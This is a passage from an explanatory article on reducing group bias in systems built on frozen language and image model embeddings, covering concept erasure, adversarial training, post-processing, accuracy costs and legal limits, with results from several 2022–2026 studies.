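where δ is the men's average vector minus the women's. The linear gender score t(x) is scaled so that its average is exactly 1 higher for men, which means that the subtraction cancels the whole difference. In the example, δ is (1.2, −0.4) and "nurse" has a score of −0.5, so it moves to (0.1, 0.7). "Surgeon" lands on the same point. The difference between medical and other jobs survives, while the one between the stereotypes disappears.

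Both methods need group labels when a developer sets them up, but not for each new applicant. They can also remove too much information. When Zhao and colleagues used INLP to remove five directions for age, a probe's accuracy at predicting age fell from 60% to 30%, while accuracy at predicting gender barely changed. Removing ten directions lowered age accuracy hardly any further, but gender accuracy fell from 95% to 55%. A developer who keeps removing directions to be safe may therefore destroy unrelated information.

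### Is a linear guarantee enough for a linear head?

After LEACE, no linear classifier can predict the group better than a constant guess, as measured by the losses that logistic regression and similar methods minimise. This partly answers Gonen and Goldberg's concern about hidden clusters when the head is itself linear. But the guarantee concerns average scores, and a decision usually depends on a cut-off. If every woman scores 0.5, half the men score 0.2 and the other half 0.8, the averages are equal, but a cut-off of 0.7 accepts half the men and no women.

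Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, prove a limit on how much acceptance rates can differ between two groups of equal size when a linear head uses a cut-off to output yes or no. If no linear classifier can identify the group with an accuracy more than ε above chance, the rates differ by at most 2ε. For example, if the best possible accuracy is 55%, the gap is at most 10 percentage points.

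The protection can fail when a linear head chooses among several categories. Suppose that after erasure the men's vectors lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the women's at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both groups average (0, 0), but a head with four categories can assign each point its own category, so its output reveals the person's gender. Ravfogel and colleagues found that heads with four to eight categories could recover gender almost perfectly from erased vectors of real biographies. They trained these heads specifically to reveal gender, so the result is a worst case. When they trained ordinary heads to tell two occupations apart, much less information about gender leaked.

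*FairSplit* (October 2026) tests the argument on trained systems. It adds a small trainable network on top of a frozen image model and splits the network's output into a "Fair Space" and a "Sensitive Space". The head uses only the Fair Space. Training penalises statistical dependence between the Fair Space and the group, and rewards dependence between the Sensitive Space and the group. The paper proves a limit on how far the groups' average scores can differ, but only for linear heads.

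In four tasks with a frozen CLIP model, a linear probe identified gender from the Fair Space with 50% to 64% accuracy, compared with about 98% from the ordinary features. A probe with two hidden layers still reached 89% to 97%. Even so, the demographic parity gap of the linear head for judging youth, mentioned earlier, fell from 0.214 to 0.091. A linear head's predictions can therefore differ much less between groups even when the group remains recoverable, which supports the reply to Gonen and Goldberg for linear heads.

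A nonlinear head can use some of the remaining bias. In a separate test with a fully trained image network, *FairSplit* reduced the parity gap from 0.528 to 0.183 with a linear head and from 0.537 to 0.231 with a nonlinear one. But the nonlinear head was trained together with the split, so a new one attached later and trained on biased labels might give a worse result.

Nonlinear erasure tries to close this loophole. In Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, an encoder turns the frozen vector x into a new vector z, and a decoder tries to rebuild x from z and the person's recorded group c. Training minimises

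reconstruction error + λ × dependence between z and c.

Because the decoder receives the group separately, the representation z can leave it out and still keep everything else. On biographies embedded with BERT, new classifiers identified gender with about 56% accuracy, close to chance, and occupation, among 28 options, with about 74% accuracy. At a similar level of erasure, the best earlier method reached about 61% on occupation. With a Llama model, occupation accuracy rose to about 81%, but gender accuracy also rose, to about 63%.

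The theory behind the method assumes that gender is independent of all the information worth keeping. That assumption fails for these biographies because occupation and gender are related in them. The researchers write that erasure "is not a fairness guarantee".

### When the groups really differ

Completely erasing group membership causes a different problem if the groups differ in the outcome that the head predicts. In the earlier lending example, 60% of Group 1 and 40% of Group 2 would repay. A linear head that gave every reliable borrower a score of 1 and everyone else 0 would produce group averages of 0.6 and 0.4, but linear erasure requires the averages to be equal. One way to do this is to subtract 0.2 from every score in Group 1. Reliable borrowers in Group 1 would then score 0.8, while equally reliable borrowers in Group 2 would score 1.

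He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove that this conflict is unavoidable. If the group and the outcome are associated, no useful linear score can have equal averages for the two groups both overall and among people with the same outcome. In their main test, on chest X-rays, the outcome was a collapsed lung and the information to hide was the presence of a chest tube, a sign of earlier treatment. A collapsed lung appeared in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without.

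| Frozen X-ray vectors | Linear head's AUC for collapsed lung | Neural network's AUC for the tube, given the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.907 | 0.870 |
| LEACE | 0.731 | 0.771 |
| LEACE within each diagnosis | 0.865 | 0.767 |

Ordinary LEACE made the linear head much worse, especially at detecting collapsed lungs in patients who had a tube. A nonlinear head lost only 0.021, because the information was still there in a form it could use. The researchers' own version, in the third row, removes only differences between people with the same diagnosis. It hid the tube about as well as ordinary LEACE and reduced accuracy far less. On pairs of facial attributes, where most associations were weak, the new version helped little.

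Erasing within each outcome makes sense when the recorded outcome is reliable, as an expert's reading of an X-ray usually is. It would be a poor choice for the biased admissions scores, because it is designed to keep group differences that follow from the label, including any caused by prejudice.

He and colleagues also tested a method that subtracts a different average from each person's vector depending on their recorded group. Among patients with the same diagnosis, it made the tube easier for a neural network to detect, raising the AUC by 0.066 to 0.142 over the unchanged vectors. A simple audit can miss such failures. After ordinary LEACE, a linear probe scores exactly 0.5 by construction when tested on the data used to set up the erasure, even if a nonlinear head could still recover the information.

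### Training the head against a gender detector

Adversarial training leaves the frozen vectors alone and changes how the head learns. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys put several shared layers on top of the embeddings, followed by two outputs, one for the suitability score and one that tries to detect gender. Training minimises

score error + λ × gender error,

with a gradient reversal layer between the shared layers and the gender detector. A gradient indicates how to change each weight to reduce an error. The reversal layer passes numbers forward unchanged, but flips the sign of the gradient on its way back. The detector therefore learns to recognise gender better, while the shared layers learn to make recognition harder. The language model stays the same throughout.

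The table gives results for all nine embedding models. The gap is again the difference between the share of the best men and the share of the best women who reached the system's top 100.

| | Lowest and highest gap | Average gap | Average share of best applicants found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither method | 0.49–0.63 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| Adversarial training | 0.19–0.49 | 0.31 | 0.76 |
| Scrubbing | 0.09–0.21 | 0.16 | 0.74 |
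| Both | 0.11–0.25 | 0.19 | 0.78 |

Deleting words such as "she" from the text (scrubbing) left a smaller gap than training the network to ignore them (adversarial training) with every embedding model except GloVe. The researchers conclude that adversarial training can add to scrubbing but shouldn't replace it.

Adding adversarial training to scrubbed text increased the average gap slightly, but seven of the nine systems found more of the best women. The gap grew in some of those seven because they found even more of the best men. An employer who looked only at the gap might reject the version that served qualified women better. These differences amount to a few people on one test set, since each qualified applicant changes a group's share by about 0.02. The comparison is also slightly uneven, because the researchers chose every system's settings partly for fairness and allowed the unscrubbed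 systems to differ more from the biased scores.

Adversarial training has no guarantee like LEACE's. After training, a weak detector may fail to find gender information that the shared layers still encode. According to Ravfogel and colleagues, Elazar and Goldberg found in 2018 that such methods leave behind some of this information, which a newly trained classifier can then recover.

### Adjusting the final decision

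Post-processing is the last place to intervene, after the model has produced its scores. In the simplest version, a lender sets a different cut-off for each group so that approval rates or error rates match. The lender doesn't need the model's vectors but must know every applicant's group.

Xian, Wan and Zhao (2025), in *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box*, adapted the idea to closed models such as GPT-4o, whose internal vectors customers can't see, and to cases where the person's group is unknown. To predict whether someone earns over $50,000, they first record the probability the model gives each answer. They then ask it to guess the person's race, once assuming a high income and once assuming a low one. Multiplying these probabilities gives an estimate for each combination of race and income. They correct the estimates using logistic regression on labelled examples, and a small fair classifier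 uses the corrected estimates to make the decision.

An invented rule shows why the guess about the group is useful. Suppose a lender approves anyone for whom

p + 0.1 × g > 0.55,

where p is the estimated chance of repayment and g is the estimated chance that the applicant belongs to the group with the lower approval rate. Two applicants both have p = 0.50. One with g = 0.9 scores 0.59 and gets the loan, while one with g = 0.1 scores 0.51 and doesn't.

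Xian and colleagues tested the method on five datasets with GPT-4o and three open models, and it generally balanced accuracy and fairness well. On the Adult income data, the method represents each person with four numbers, while the smallest Llama model's embedding uses 4,096. With fewer than 1,000 training examples, the four numbers worked better than either the embeddings or the original table. Embeddings did best only when there were many more examples.

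Leaving out the guesses about the group usually made the results worse. One exception was COMPAS, a dataset on reoffending, where the models' answers predicted race poorly (66% balanced accuracy) and so added little. The method also requires an interface that returns answer probabilities. GPT-4o's interface returned only the 20 most likely options, so the researchers had to fill in a very low value for some of the 28 occupations in another dataset.

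Post-processing that equalises error rates also can't correct label bias, because it relies on the recorded outcomes.

### What fairness costs in accuracy

When groups differ in the recorded outcome, equal acceptance rates force some errors. *FairSplit* cites a proof that the two groups' error rates must add up to at least

difference in outcome rates − demographic parity gap.

In the lending example, 60% of borrowers in Group 1 and 40% in Group 2 are reliable. A lender with perfect foresight who had to approve exactly half of each group would refuse ten reliable borrowers of every 100 in Group 1 and approve ten unreliable ones of every 100 in Group 2. The two 10% error rates add up to 20%, the minimum possible.

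The loss in accuracy grows with the difference between the groups' outcome rates. *FairSplit* varied that difference while keeping the frozen model and the task the same. Average precision, a measure of accuracy, fell by 0.9 points when the rates differed by 5 points and by 6.7 when they differed by 45.

If prejudice caused the difference in the records, some of this loss in accuracy is not real. In the recruitment study, scrubbing the text for OpenAI's smaller embedding model increased the average error against the biased scores from 0.062 to 0.082. But the system also found a larger share of the applicants who were best by the fair scores, 0.73 on average instead of 0.68. A company that has only the biased scores would see the increase in error but not this improvement.

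### Legal limits and missing group data

The most direct remedy, setting a separate cut-off for each group, carries a serious legal risk for American employers. Since 1991 the Civil Rights Act has barred them from adjusting employment test scores, or using different cut-offs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Replacing the recorded group with an estimate, as in the invented lending rule, may not avoid the problem, because people still benefit from seeming to belong to a group. Erasure and adversarial training are probably easier to defend, since the finished system applies the same calculation to everyone, but they still use group labels during development.

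Those labels are often missing. Outside mortgage lending, American lenders generally may not ask applicants their race or sex. *FairSplit* still worked fairly well when some labels were missing. In one image task, the parity gap was 0.528 without the method, 0.183 with complete labels, and 0.280 with 30% of them missing. But when 30% of the labels were wrong, the improvement disappeared. A company that guesses missing labels from names could therefore do worse than one that uses fewer, reliable labels.

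### Another model, or none

Replacing one frozen model with another can be easier than correcting it. In the scrubbed CVs, the gap between qualified men and women ranged from 0.09 with OpenAI's smaller model to 0.21 with MiniLM, a small open one. Leakage was a poor basis for choosing a model, since MiniLM and fastText revealed gender least after scrubbing but had two of the four largest gaps. Comparing the finished systems on the employer's own task is safer. The choice matters even more in search, where no head can correct the vectors, as Jouanneau and colleagues' French tests showed.

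Some tasks don't need a language model's embeddings. On the Adult data, heads trained on the original table did better than heads trained on Llama embeddings until the training set became large. Written applications have no such table, but an expert rubric like Isley and colleagues' can replace the embeddings.
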